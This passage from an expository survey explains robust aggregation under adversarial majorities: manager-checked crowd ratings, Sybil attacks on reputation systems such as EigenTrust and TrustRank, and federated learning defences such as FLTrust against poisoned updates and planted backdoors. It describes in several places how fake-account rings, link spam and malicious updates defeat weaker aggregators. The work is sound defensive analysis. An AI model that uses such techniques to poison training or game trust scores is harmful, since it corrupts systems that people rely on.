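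The method does not have to decide which raters are honest. Some of the αn rows may come from corrupted raters, but this does little harm because a row gets a high score only if the manager likes its picks. A few bad rows might match the manager's sample by luck, but the proof shows that the average of αn rows is very unlikely to look much better on the sample than it really is.

### The two budgets

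Theorem 1 gives the number of ratings that each rater (k) and the manager (k₀) must supply:

k ≥ C₁ / (βα³ε⁴)

k₀ ≥ C₂ × ln(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

C₁ and C₂ are constants that the theorem doesn't specify. If both conditions hold, then with probability at least 99%, the average quality of the selected items is at most ε below that of the true best βn items.

The manager's formula comes from comparing lists. It includes a factor of 1/β because only a fraction β of randomly chosen items appear on any one list. Estimating an average to within ε takes about 1/ε² observations, and the logarithm accounts for the number of candidates. The table shows both formulas for β = 10% and ε = 0.1, with the constants set to 1.

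| Honest fraction | Ratings per rater | Ratings by the manager |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 million | 5,500 |
| 20% | 12.5 million | 6,200 |
| 10% | 100 million | 6,900 |
| 5% | 800 million | 7,600 |

Halving the honest fraction multiplies each rater's work by eight but adds only about 700 ratings to the manager's. Halving ε adds more work, multiplying the raters' by 16 and the manager's by a little over four.

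The number of items each rater must rate doesn't grow with the total number of items, as long as the number of raters grows in proportion. If there are more items than raters, it increases by a factor of m/n, because every item must be rated at least once. The number of items the manager must rate stays the same in both cases.

### What the guarantee is worth in practice

Even with constants of 1, the guarantee for α = 20% in the table applies only to collections of at least 12.5 million items. A class of 10,000 doesn't have that many essays, and no student could grade that many. The real constants are larger. Starting the proof from a smaller ε to allow for the corrupted raters' influence multiplies the raters' budget by 34. One step in the analysis of the manager's ratings has an explicit constant of 192, and at a 1% chance of failure, that step alone requires about 1.3 million ratings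 from the manager.

These numbers are enough for the proof to work, but the method may need far fewer ratings. In the permuted-copy example, 100 ratings by the manager were plenty. Steinhardt and colleagues think the raters' budget is probably not optimal, and they hope for one proportional to ln(1/α)/(min(α,β)ε²), which would be about 1,600 ratings for α = 20%. They show that the manager's budget is already close to the minimum, since any method needs at least a number of ratings proportional to 1/(βε²) when α is no larger than β. Their paper is theoretical and includes no measurements of how many ratings the raters or the manager would need to make on real data.

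The dependence on α³ also appears in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016), which treats the crowd-rating paper as an early version of its own results. Its method for finding groups in a random network when an adversary controls part of it needs about 1/α³ links per member. The best efficient method for networks without an adversary needs about 1/α². Allowing arbitrary corruption may therefore increase the amount of data needed by much less than the table suggests.

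Large rating systems currently operate far below the proven budget. In Community Notes, users of the social network X write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, analysed 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes. A typical rater had scored less than 1% of the notes, or fewer than about 3,700. The system also fills in a sparse table, but it uses no trusted ratings. It separates each rater's ideology from the quality of the note, and a note gets a high score only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

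Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings, after adjustment for ideology, match the quality scores estimated from everyone's ratings. On notes with many ratings, their method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the existing method to reach the same accuracy. It still relies on agreement, so a majority that used permuted copies could defeat it. A manager would solve that problem only if users accepted the manager's judgment. Goyal and colleagues note that declaring any note's true quality is hard to do without criticism from at least one political camp.

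### When only one rater in a thousand is honest

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, show that a much smaller honest group can be enough if the crowd is enormous. Each of their reviewers gives a yes/no label to r randomly chosen items. Honest reviewers err on each item independently with probability p. A manager who knows the true labels of a constant number of random items can recover nearly all the others whenever

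α > 1/(2−2p)^r.

If each reviewer labels ten items and honest reviewers never err, the fraction of honest reviewers only has to exceed one in 1,024. That threshold rises to one in 357 if honest reviewers err 10% of the time, and to one in 58 if they err 25% of the time.

The threshold comes from counting combinations of labels. With r = 2, two items have four possible combinations, and the threshold is one quarter when honest reviewers never err. Suppose 30% of reviewers are honest. Then at least about 30% of those who labelled a given pair of items report the correct combination. The other three combinations share at most 70%, so at least one of them falls below one quarter and must be false. If only 25% of reviewers were honest, the others could split equally among the three false combinations. All four combinations would then be equally common, and the labels would contain no information.

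Meister and Valiant's algorithm can work with data that rule out just one combination of labels for each pair of items. If the data rule out "A is good and B is bad", then B must be good if A is. For any item, at least one of its two possible labels would settle the labels of at least half of the other items in this way. The algorithm provisionally gives every item the label that would settle fewer of the others, and the manager checks a random sample. If all the checked items match, nearly all the provisional labels are right. If one doesn't match, its correct label settles at least half of the others, and the algorithm repeats the procedure on the rest.

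This needs about n^r reviewers to cover every set of r items. Ignoring constants, 1,000 items would need about a million reviewers at two labels each and 10³⁰ at ten labels each. The result for one honest reviewer in 1,024 therefore shows what information the labels can contain, but no company could use it to run such a crowd. Fast recovery also needs a number of known labels that grows with 4^r, which is about a million for r = 10. A much slower method would need only a few hundred, ignoring constants.

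Meister and Valiant suggest that the method could also find the preferences of one group of customers, such as students, in a large survey that didn't record who was a student. The students would take the place of the honest reviewers, and a few newly hired students would supply the known answers. It is an open question whether a method could combine Meister and Valiant's small number of labels per person with a crowd of the size that Steinhardt and colleagues consider.

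### Removing workers who fail a check

Sometimes a company wants a rule for labelling future items as well as labels for the present ones. Zeng and Shen (2023) study threshold functions in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*. These rules label an item positive if some score exceeds a cut-off, as in a spam filter that adds up points for suspicious words. "Semi-verified" means the learner has a little trusted data and a lot of untrusted data. "PAC" (probably approximately correct) means the learned rule very probably errs on only a small fraction of new items.

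Zeng and Shen ask several workers about each item and use the size of the majority to decide when to consult a trusted expert. Suppose 20% of the workers are honest and each errs on any item at most 1% of the time. Even if all the corrupted workers give the same wrong answer, only about 80.2% of the crowd can be wrong, so any larger majority must be right. The algorithm samples only some of the workers, so it leaves a margin and accepts the majority answer only when at least about 95% of the sample agrees.

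If the majority is smaller, the expert labels the item, and the algorithm removes all workers who got it wrong. This removes at least about 2.5% of the pool, while honest workers who made a mistake make up no more than 0.2% of the pool. The algorithm restarts with the remaining workers until at least 70% of them are honest and a majority vote is safe. Corrupted workers can avoid removal only by answering correctly, which makes their labels useful.

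For a fixed honest fraction, the number of expert labels doesn't depend on how many items the learner needs, and the number of crowd labels is a constant multiple of what error-free learning would take. Zeng and Shen can reduce the number of crowd labels further by asking workers which of two items is more likely to be positive. Such comparisons are often easier than labeling, as when medical residents judge which of two patients is more seriously ill, but the algorithm needs many of them.

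The method requires honest workers to have an error rate below α/16, which is 1.25% when 20% of workers are honest. Otherwise, each round could remove a larger share of the honest workers than of the others. The analysis also treats each worker's chance of error on an item as fixed, so it doesn't cover workers who find out which items the expert has labelled.

### When honest raters disagree with the manager

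Steinhardt and colleagues can accept much less accurate raters, but only under two assumptions. One is that honest raters broadly share the manager's ranking, though their expected ratings can differ from the manager's, for example because they grade more harshly. If the manager thinks one item is better than another by some amount, an honest rater's expected ratings must differ in the same direction by at least 1/L of that amount, apart from a small tolerance ε₀. The loss of quality is then at most (L+1)ε + ε₀.

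Suppose the manager rates items as good or bad, and honest raters agree with the manager only 60% of the time. Their expected rating is 0.6 for a good item and 0.4 for a bad one, so L is 5 and the bound is 6ε. If their expected ratings equaled the manager's, L would be 1 and the bound would be 2ε. To get the same guarantee from the less accurate raters, ε has to be a third as large, which requires 81 times as many ratings per rater and at least nine times as many from the manager.

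A shared bias is worse than random error because collecting more ratings doesn't remove it. If all the honest students overrate long essays, their complete list will favour long essays, and ε₀ includes the resulting loss. The manager's own biases don't count as errors, because the theorem defines quality as the manager's expected rating. An instructor who overrates long essays will therefore get a selection that favours long essays.

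The other assumption is that honest raters' errors are independent across raters and items. Students who discuss an essay before grading it may all make the same mistake. The manager's ratings would still favour the best available rows, but the proof would no longer guarantee that any of those rows are good. Goyal and colleagues say that independence and equal competence rarely hold in politically charged settings. Community Notes raters also score a non-random selection of notes, whereas Steinhardt and colleagues assign items at random. A course can assign essays at random, but a review site can't do the same if its customers choose what to rate.

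## Reputation networks in which fake accounts outnumber real ones

The guarantees for crowd ratings assume that at least a known fraction α of the raters is honest. That assumption isn't safe on a site where anyone can open an account for free. If the site has 1,000 honest members, one person with a short program can open 9,000 accounts and bring α down to 10%, or 99,000 and bring it down to 1%. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this tactic of posing as many participants. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share files or tasks without a central server, but its argument holds wherever accounts are easy to open. It would apply to AI agents too, since one operator can start thousands of copies of an agent and give each its own name.

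### Why it is hard to count participants

Douceur distinguishes an entity, such as a person or a computer, from the identities it presents to others. If no trusted authority matches identities to entities, a member can accept identities that it has tested itself or that others vouch for. Douceur proves that both approaches have serious limits.

A test has to demand something that one entity can't easily do for two identities at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. The puzzle must be easy enough for the honest member with the weakest computer, so an attacker whose computer is 50 times as powerful can pass as 50 members. All the tests must also run at the same time, or the attacker could use the same computer to pass them for any number of identities, one after another.

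Vouching makes things worse. If members accept anyone for whom three accepted identities vouch, an attacker with three accepted identities can add any number of others. Even an attacker with the weakest computer gains if honest members run their tests at different times. With 300 honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of three and get 100 identities, each vouched for by three honest members. A system that tolerates corruption in up to a third of its identities would then tolerate it in only a third of one per cent of its participants.

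Douceur concludes that large networks can't prevent Sybil attacks in practice without some central authority. This authority may be easy to overlook. For example, systems that identify computers by their internet addresses rely on whoever allocates the addresses, and a technical change to the address system could unintentionally remove the protection.

### A ring of fakes

A network that can't limit the number of accounts can still try to limit their influence. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed a way to do this for file-sharing networks, where malicious members answered searches with decoy files that didn't work.

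In EigenTrust, each member scores every other member by subtracting bad downloads from good ones, replaces negative scores with zero and divides each score by the total. Suppose a member has had six more good downloads than bad ones from Ann, two more from Ben and three fewer from Carl. It gives 75% of its trust to Ann, 25% to Ben and none to Carl. The division prevents members from gaining influence by reporting enormous scores, but replacing negative scores with zero gives Carl the same score as a stranger.

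These shares form a table C, with one row for each member who gives trust and one column for each member who receives it. A basic version of the global trust scores, t, satisfies

t = Cᵀt,

where Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns exchanged. Each member's score is the sum of the trust that others give it, weighted by their own scores. A computer can find t by starting with equal scores and applying C repeatedly, which is another form of the reweighting loop. The method assumes that members who provide good files also rate others honestly.

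A ring of fake accounts that trust only one another can take over this score. Suppose honest members give 2% of their trust to fakes, perhaps because some fakes once supplied a good file. In each round, honest members lose 2% of the trust they still have, and none comes back. Honest members hold less than half of all trust after 35 rounds, 13% after 100, and eventually almost none.

PageRank, a formula for ranking web pages by their links, redistributes a fixed share of every page's score, often 15%, equally among all pages in each round. In a reputation network, this returns some trust to honest members, but a member with 1,000 accounts gets 1,000 times as much of the redistributed trust as a member with one.

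### Restarting from known honest members

EigenTrust instead returns this trust to a few pre-trusted members, such as the people who designed the network. Its full formula is

t = (1−a)Cᵀt + a·p,

where a is the share of trust that it returns in each round, and p divides that share among the pre-trusted members, who serve as anchors.

Suppose that every pre-trusted member is honest, that honest members as a group give 2% of their trust to fakes, and that a is 0.15. Let F be the fakes' share of all trust once the scores stop changing. Fakes keep 85% of F in each round, and they receive 0.85 × 2%, or 1.7%, of the trust that honest members hold. Therefore

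F = 0.85F + 0.017(1−F),

which gives F = 0.017/0.167, or about 10%. The number of fakes doesn't appear in the equation. The table compares this result with a restart that is spread equally over all accounts.

| Fakes as a share of accounts | Fakes' trust, equal restart | Fakes' trust, pre-trusted restart |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 10% |
| 90% | 91% | 10% |
| 99% | 99% | 10% |

The links from honest members to fakes determine the damage. If honest members gave fakes 1% of their trust, fakes would end up with 5% of the total. If they gave 5%, fakes would end up with 22%, and if they gave about 18%, fakes would end up with half. Mistakes by highly trusted members matter more because these members have more trust to give.

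The ring still helps the fakes. If they gave all their trust back to honest members, they would hold only 1.7% of the total, so trusting one another multiplies their share by six. A larger a would reduce this effect. With a = 0.3, the fakes' share falls to 4.5%, but the scores depend more on the views of the pre-trusted members and less on everyone else's experience. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) studies this kind of trade-off, treating spam resistance and ranking distortion as the two main properties to compare.

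### What malicious groups achieved in simulations

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 63 honest members, three of them pre-trusted. They added malicious members, raising their share of the network from 0% to 70% in steps of 10 percentage points. The malicious members connected to the best-connected members, answered many searches and always sent bad files. Downloaders chose a source with probability proportional to its trust score, except that 10% of choices went to members with a score of zero.

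In one experiment, the malicious members formed a ring in which each gave all its trust to the next. When they made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Honest members' mistakes explain much of that 10%, since 5% of downloads were bad even without malicious members. The results were similar when malicious members were in the majority. Kamvar and colleagues attribute EigenTrust's success to the pre-trusted members, without whom a ring would greatly raise its members' scores.

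The simulations assume that someone calculates the scores correctly. The proposed network has no central server, so several members calculate each score and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a group with over 40% of the network could change the results. The experiments with a malicious majority therefore test EigenTrust against false ratings but not false calculations. A company that calculates the scores on its own computers wouldn't have this weakness, though the network's members would have to trust the company.

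Malicious members did better when they earned trust from honest ones:

- Twenty malicious members, in a network with 53 honest ones, sent good files some of the time. They did the most harm when half of their files were good, and 28% of all downloads were then bad.
- Forty malicious members, in a network with 63 honest ones, divided the work. Some sent only good files and passed the trust they earned to others, who sent only bad ones. By supplying about 500 good files, the group could cause about 5,000 bad downloads, compared with about 2,500 for the same effort when each member mixed good and bad files.

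The second strategy works because a member can supply good files and still give dishonest ratings. Such members never attract complaints about their uploads, so they can keep passing on trust indefinitely.

EigenTrust doesn't address an attacker who sends one virus in every hundred uploads and good files the rest of the time. This attacker has 98 more good uploads than bad ones out of every hundred, which is an excellent record unless a single bad file can do serious damage.

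### Spreading trust from hand-checked websites

Search engines face the same problem because anyone can create thousands of pages that link to one another. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) applied a similar formula to the web, with links in place of ratings. Each site divides its trust equally among the sites it links to, and 15% of all trust returns to a set of hand-checked sites in each round. The method relies on the observation that good sites rarely link to spam.

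Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista. They wanted to start from sites that lead to many others, so they ranked sites by how much of the web their outgoing links could reach. Spammers were common near the top of this list because some had copied an entire web directory to attract links. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites, removed those that no major directory listed and examined the best 1,250 of the remaining 7,900 by hand. They kept 178, requiring each to have an identifiable owner, such as a university, government body or company, that controlled its contents.

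"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" compared TrustRank with PageRank on 748 sites, 135 of which were spam. It divided the PageRank list into 20 groups that each held 5% of the total score, and the TrustRank list into groups with the same numbers of sites. Almost 20% of the sample sites in PageRank's second group were spam, rising to 50% in the ninth and tenth. TrustRank's top five groups contained almost no spam. Spam sites from PageRank's second group fell by an average of seven groups under TrustRank, while good sites mostly kept their positions.

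Only 18% of the sample was spam, so the experiment doesn't test a web that is mostly spam. It also relied on one of the researchers to judge which sites were spam, though he had learned the criteria by watching search-engine staff work. Still, the experiment shows that checking 1,250 sites can improve the ranking of millions of sites.

Spammers can arrange for good sites to link to bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe spammers who post links on unmoderated message boards, and others who publish useful material, such as copies of software manuals, to attract links to a site that also contains hidden links to spam. Both tactics would raise the 2% in the earlier calculation. Similar methods of passing trust can be used on documents that a language model retrieves, where the same weakness would matter.

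### Why some members have to count differently

A useful reputation score cannot resist fakes without choosing some trusted members. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, except useless ones such as giving everyone the same score. As Traupman explains, a function is symmetric if relabelling the members leaves their reputations unchanged, so that only a member's position in the network matters. A function is sybilproof if nobody can improve their reputation by creating fake accounts.

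Suppose an attacker in a network of 1,000 members opens 1,000 more accounts and has them rate one another exactly as the real members do. Every real member, including the one with the highest score, then has a double in an identical position. By the swap argument, a symmetric function must give each double the same score as the original, so the attacker has an account that nobody outranks.

If we measure trust from a chosen honest member, the original and the copy are no longer interchangeable. The attacker can copy all the ratings but can't make the chosen member trust the copy. If no chain of trust leads from that member to the copied accounts, they all score zero.

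A score with a chosen starting point can still fall short of being fully sybilproof, as EigenTrust's does. In the worked example, suppose all the trust that honest members give to fakes goes to one account. If that account passes its trust back to honest members, it holds 1.7% of the total. If its owner opens a second account and the two trust only each other, the first account's share rises to 5.5%, which in a network with 1,000 honest members is about 60 times the average honest member's share. The fakes still hold only 10% in total, but their best account could rank very high.

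Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which scores based on paths or flows from a chosen member are sybilproof. One such score treats each rating as a pipe with limited capacity and measures the maximum flow from the chosen member to the member being scored. Traupman describes a scheme by Feldman and colleagues that uses this maximum flow. If the pipes from honest members to fakes have a combined capacity of 3, no fake can score more than 3, no matter how many extra accounts are opened.

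However, maximum flow scores each account separately, so a thousand fakes could each score 3. A buyer choosing one seller might still prefer it because it limits what one account can gain from supporters. A site that adds up members' votes needs a limit on the total that all fakes can hold, which EigenTrust provides.

### Who chooses the trusted members

When trust starts from chosen members, its reliability depends on how well they are chosen. Suppose an attacker bribes one of three pre-trusted members or takes over its account. That member then gives all its trust to fakes, including its third of the 15% that returns to pre-trusted members in every round. In the worked example, the fakes' share rises from 10% to (0.017 + 0.05)/0.167, or 40%. If the attacker captured one of 178 pre-trusted members instead, the share would rise only to 10.7%.

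A larger trusted group limits the damage from one bad choice, but it requires checking more members and raises the chance that at least one is corrupt. Kamvar and colleagues recommend choosing very few members because they consider it essential that none belongs to a malicious group. Gyöngyi and colleagues chose many more, but they could check public websites with known owners. The designers of an anonymous network may know only one another well enough to trust.

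Relying on pre-trusted members also concentrates power. With three of them and a = 0.15, each is guaranteed at least 5% of all trust, whatever the other members think of them. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) objects that a system with pre-trusted members isn't fully distributed. This objection is especially strong against EigenTrust, because Kamvar and colleagues wanted members to enforce the rules without a central authority. They do let members combine the global scores with their own experience, so a member can avoid someone who has treated it badly even if the rest of the network rates them highly.

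Each member can instead measure trust starting from itself, which is more decentralised. No group then has special power over everyone's scores, and an attacker has to deceive each member's own contacts. But an account no longer has a single reputation that everyone can look up, and a member who has dealt with few others has little information to start from.

Honest members far from the starting points also score badly. Suppose everyone divides their trust equally among ten others. With a = 0.15, a member with only one supporter gets 8.5% of that supporter's score, and a member three such steps from a starting point gets 0.06% of the starting point's score. In the TrustRank experiment, more than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so they scored zero whether they were good or bad. Of the 1,000 sampled sites, 43 couldn't be evaluated, mostly East Asian ones without an English translation.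 If the people who choose the starting sites can't read a language, good sites in that language may get little trust because few of the chosen sites link to them.

EigenTrust reserves 10% of downloads for members with zero trust so that newcomers can earn a reputation. An attacker can exploit this by opening an account, sending one bad file, and then replacing the account with a new one. If 990 fakes and ten honest newcomers respond equally often, the newcomers serve only 1% of these downloads. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making accounts harder to open, for example by requiring each new member to solve a puzzle that only a person can solve. Douceur's results suggest that this would limit the number of fakes, though an attacker with enough resources could still open many.

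Newcomers may have to accept some disadvantage wherever people can easily change their identities. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. This can sustain a lot of cooperation because someone who cheats and opens a new account has to go through that treatment again, but honest newcomers have to go through it too.

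## Federated learning with mostly malicious clients

EigenTrust and TrustRank start from members or websites that someone has already checked. A company that trains a model on its customers' phones seldom knows which phones it can trust, and an attacker may be able to add fake ones. But the company can label a few examples itself, and in *FLTrust* (2020), Cao, Fang and colleagues proposed using a small, clean dataset of this kind as the trusted starting point.

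Federated learning trains one model on data that stays on many separate devices, called clients. Google has used it for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard. In each round, a server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains the model a little further on its own data and returns a list of changes to the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the model and starts the next round.

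Updates are usually combined with FedAvg, an average that gives more weight to clients with more data. One malicious client can control this average. If nine honest clients would raise a parameter by 1 and a tenth with the same amount of data sends −109, the average is −10. Some attackers want to ruin the whole model, while others want to plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally except on inputs with a certain mark, such as a logo in the corner of an image.

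Disagreement is harder to interpret in federated learning than in crowd labelling. Honest workers labelling the same photograph should usually agree, but honest clients send different updates because they train on different data. A phone whose owner writes in Welsh will send an unusual update even if nobody has tampered with it.

### Why the median, trimmed mean and Krum need an honest majority

Three well-known replacements for the average compare the clients' updates with one another. One of them, the median, takes the middle value of each parameter separately. If six of ten clients send the same false value, that value is the median.

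For each parameter, the trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest values and averages the rest, as Guo and Kong's truncated mean does for forecasts. The server has to set k to at least the number of malicious clients, because their values may all be at the same end. With four malicious clients out of ten, this leaves two values, and both are certain to lie within the range of the honest ones. With six malicious clients, the server would have to remove twelve values, but there are only ten.

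Krum selects one client's whole update. If f of the n clients may be malicious, it scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n−f−2 closest other updates, then selects the update with the lowest score. With eleven clients and f = 5, the score uses the four closest updates. If five malicious clients send identical updates, each has four others at a distance of zero and so gets a score of zero, the lowest possible. Honest updates almost never match exactly, so Krum selects a malicious update even though six of the eleven clients are honest.

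An honest majority among all clients may not be enough, because servers often use only some of the clients in each round. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, point out that most of the clients in a given round can then be malicious by chance. If 40% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients at random, at least six will be malicious in about one round in six.

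Malicious updates are harder to detect when clients' data differ, because honest updates are then far apart too. Cao and colleagues tested Krum, the median and the trimmed mean on handwritten digits with such data and only 20% malicious clients. An attack designed for Krum raised its error rate from 10% to 91%. The median's error rate rose from 6% to 43% under an attack designed for the median and the trimmed mean, and to 90% under one designed for FLTrust.

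The rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Krum had an error rate of 54% without any attack, compared with 16% for FedAvg. Cao and colleagues attribute such losses of accuracy to leaving out some of the clients' updates.

### How FLTrust weights an update

In FLTrust, the server trains on its own clean examples, called the root dataset, in the same way as a client trains on its data. This gives the server an update of its own, g₀, with which it compares each client's update gᵢ in four steps:

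1. It calculates the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
2. It uses this cosine as the client's trust weight, or zero if the cosine is negative.
3. It rescales gᵢ to the same length as g₀, so that a client can't gain influence by sending huge numbers.
4. It averages the rescaled updates by trust weight.

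Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the server's update is (1, 0). One client is honest and three are malicious.

| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust weight | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Malicious 1 | (−10, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| Malicious 2 | (−10, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| Malicious 3 | (3, −4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |

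The plain mean of the four updates is (−4.05, −0.85), which would move the first parameter a long way in the wrong direction. The median is no better, at (−4.6, 0). FLTrust gives

(0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.6 × (0.6, −0.8)) / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ (0.71, 0).

The first parameter now moves the right way, although three quarters of the clients are malicious. But the third malicious client keeps a weight of 0.6, and its attack has cancelled out the honest client's update to the second parameter. That update would have raised the parameter by 0.6, perhaps because the honest client had data that the server lacked.

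If all three malicious clients sent (3, −4), the result would be about (0.66, −0.37), and the second parameter would move the wrong way. They couldn't reverse the first parameter's movement, because an update only gets weight if it moves that parameter in the server's direction. The root dataset therefore protects what the server can learn from it, but malicious clients can still outweigh honest ones where clients have information that the server doesn't. Half of all possible directions have a positive cosine with the server's update, so an update in any of them gets some weight.

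### The guarantee and its assumptions

Cao and colleagues prove that the distance between FLTrust's model and the best possible model stays bounded for any number of malicious clients. Like the guarantee for crowd ratings checked by a manager, this one holds without an honest majority.

The proof assumes that the model's expected loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which is generally not true of neural networks. It also assumes that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover the differences between clients' data that make federated learning difficult. Part of the bound remains however long training lasts. That part is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of root examples, so halving it takes about four times as many. A bounded distance also doesn't rule out a backdoor,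 which may need only a small change to the model.

### What FLTrust achieved in tests

The evidence for neural networks therefore comes from experiments. Cao and colleagues used six datasets, with a root dataset that normally had 100 examples. Most tests had 100 clients, but the medical one had 40 and the one on phone-sensor data had 30, one for each person who supplied data. The table gives the worst error rates across five kinds of attack, with 20% malicious clients. The last column is for attacks adapted to FLTrust, and gives the share of malicious clients at which FLTrust still did about as well as FedAvg does without an attack.

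| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | Median, worst attack | FLTrust, worst attack | Malicious share tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, equal client data | 4% | 13% | 4% | over 60% |
| Digits, unequal client data | 4% | 90% | 6% | over 40% |
| Clothing images | 10% | 27% | 14% | up to 60% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16% | 82% | 20% | up to 60% |
| Activity from phone sensors | 3% | 13% | 5% | up to 40% |
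| Tissue images | 10% | 47% | 14% | over 40% |

Cao and colleagues also report that FLTrust tolerated up to 90% malicious clients on digits with unequal data, even under the adaptive attack, but the range of 40–60% across all the datasets is a safer guide. Backdoors were less of a problem, working on at most 3% of the marked inputs with 20% malicious clients. On the unequal digits, their success rate stayed close to zero with up to 95% malicious clients.

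In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows everything about the training process, including the server's update and every honest client's update. The attacker starts from an existing attack and repeatedly adjusts the malicious updates to push the combined update as far as possible in the wrong direction. This is a demanding test, but the search may miss the best attack, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger ones may exist.

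They also changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered on the unequal digits:

- Training on the 100 root examples alone gave an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. The clients' data were therefore well worth using, even if some clients might be malicious.
- Keeping negative weights raised the error to 28% without an attack and to at least 90% under every attack. In crowd labelling, a negative weight can turn a consistent liar's answers into useful ones, but it didn't help here.
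- Leaving updates at their original length made little difference under most attacks, but the error rose to 94% when clients enlarged their backdoor updates.
- Including the server's own update in the average, with a weight of 1, raised the error to 94% under the adaptive attack. Cao and colleagues explain the poor results of this version by the small size of the root dataset.

In a more recent test, described in *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) first trained a model on one computer to recognise ten kinds of sketch, such as clouds and doughnuts, then continued training only its last layer on ten clients. Their root dataset was 1,000 sketches from the data for the first stage. A company that trains a model before sending it to clients could likewise keep some of its original data as a root dataset.

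Under plain averaging, a backdoor worked on 21.9% of marked sketches when 30% of the clients were malicious, and on 31.3% when half were. FLTrust reduced these rates to 1.8% and 4.0% with no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary sketches. It gave no protection when every client was malicious, because it uses the server's own update only to weight and rescale the clients' updates, and the average then contains only malicious ones.

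### When the root dataset is unrepresentative

Cao and colleagues made the root dataset less representative by taking more of its examples from one class. An even split between ten classes would put 10% in each. The table shows the resulting error rates, again with 20% malicious clients.

| Root examples from one class | Clothing, no attack | Clothing, worst attack | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, worst attack |
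|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 14% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 12% | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 15% | 90% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 16% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Guessing among ten classes would give an error rate of 90%. FLTrust coped with a moderate imbalance, but the rows for 60% show that a company might not discover that its root dataset was inadequate until somebody attacked. Without an attack, the error was only three or four percentage points higher than with an even split, so the dataset could easily seem good enough.

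*KeTS* (2025) argues that FLTrust is also vulnerable when clients' data differ greatly, because no single root dataset can then resemble all of them. It instead bases each client's trust score partly on that client's earlier updates. *FoggyTrust* (2026) divides the clients into groups and calculates trust scores within each group. This helped against clients that altered their updates directly, but not against clients that trained on false labels for photographs or clothing. Updates based on false labels can look plausible and agree with one another. Mistakes in the scores also mattered more in a group of ten clients than in the whole system of 100.

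FLTrust also depends on a clean root dataset. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if an insider tampers with the dataset, or if the company collects the data from the internet and some of the examples are malicious. They recommend asking employees to create and label the examples, which is practical when only 100 are needed. But a company may not have suitable data, and *FL-OA* (2026) describes the need for a clean root dataset as an obstacle to practical use. It proposes that a third party hold the data and audit the updates, so that the server no longer needs its own examples but has to trust the auditor.

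Mai and colleagues show that even fairly poor data can help. For a task with handwritten letters and digits, they gave the server 900 artificial images in a cursive font, often with only the uppercase or only the lowercase form of a letter. For CIFAR-10, they used 900 photographs from another collection, which had no pictures of frogs, one of the ten classes.

Mai and colleagues' server can filter out updates that point away from its own update or seem likely to increase its error. It combines the rest with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and limits the length of the result. It then trains the combined model a little on its own data, which can correct some of the harm from malicious updates that passed the filter. They report large gains in accuracy, in some cases with more than half of the clients malicious. The attackers they tested either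 reversed their updates or trained on shifted labels, and didn't adapt to the filter.

### Correcting updates instead of discarding them

FLTrust gives no weight to an honest client whose unusual data lead to an update with a negative cosine. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, consider this too crude. Their method, BR-DRAG, also calculates a trusted update r from a root dataset, but it turns every client's update towards r and then gives all of them equal weight. For a client's update g, the corrected version is

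v = (1−λ) × (‖r‖/‖g‖) × g + λ × r, with λ = c × (1 − cosine of g and r).

The vertical bars stand for length, and c is a setting between 0 and 1. If g points the same way as r, λ is zero and only the length changes. The further g points away from r, the more of r the server mixes in.

Xiao and colleagues set c to 0.5 in their experiments. In the four-client example, this would change the honest update to (0.82, 0.54) and the third malicious one to (0.68, −0.64). The two updates of (−10, 0) would each become (1, 0), the same as the server's update. The average would then be (0.875, −0.025).

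With this setting, every corrected update moves in the server's direction by at least half the length of the server's update, whatever the client sent. Training therefore continues even if most clients try to reverse it, but progress then depends heavily on the root dataset. The attack on the second parameter still works, because the third malicious client now has the same weight as the honest one.

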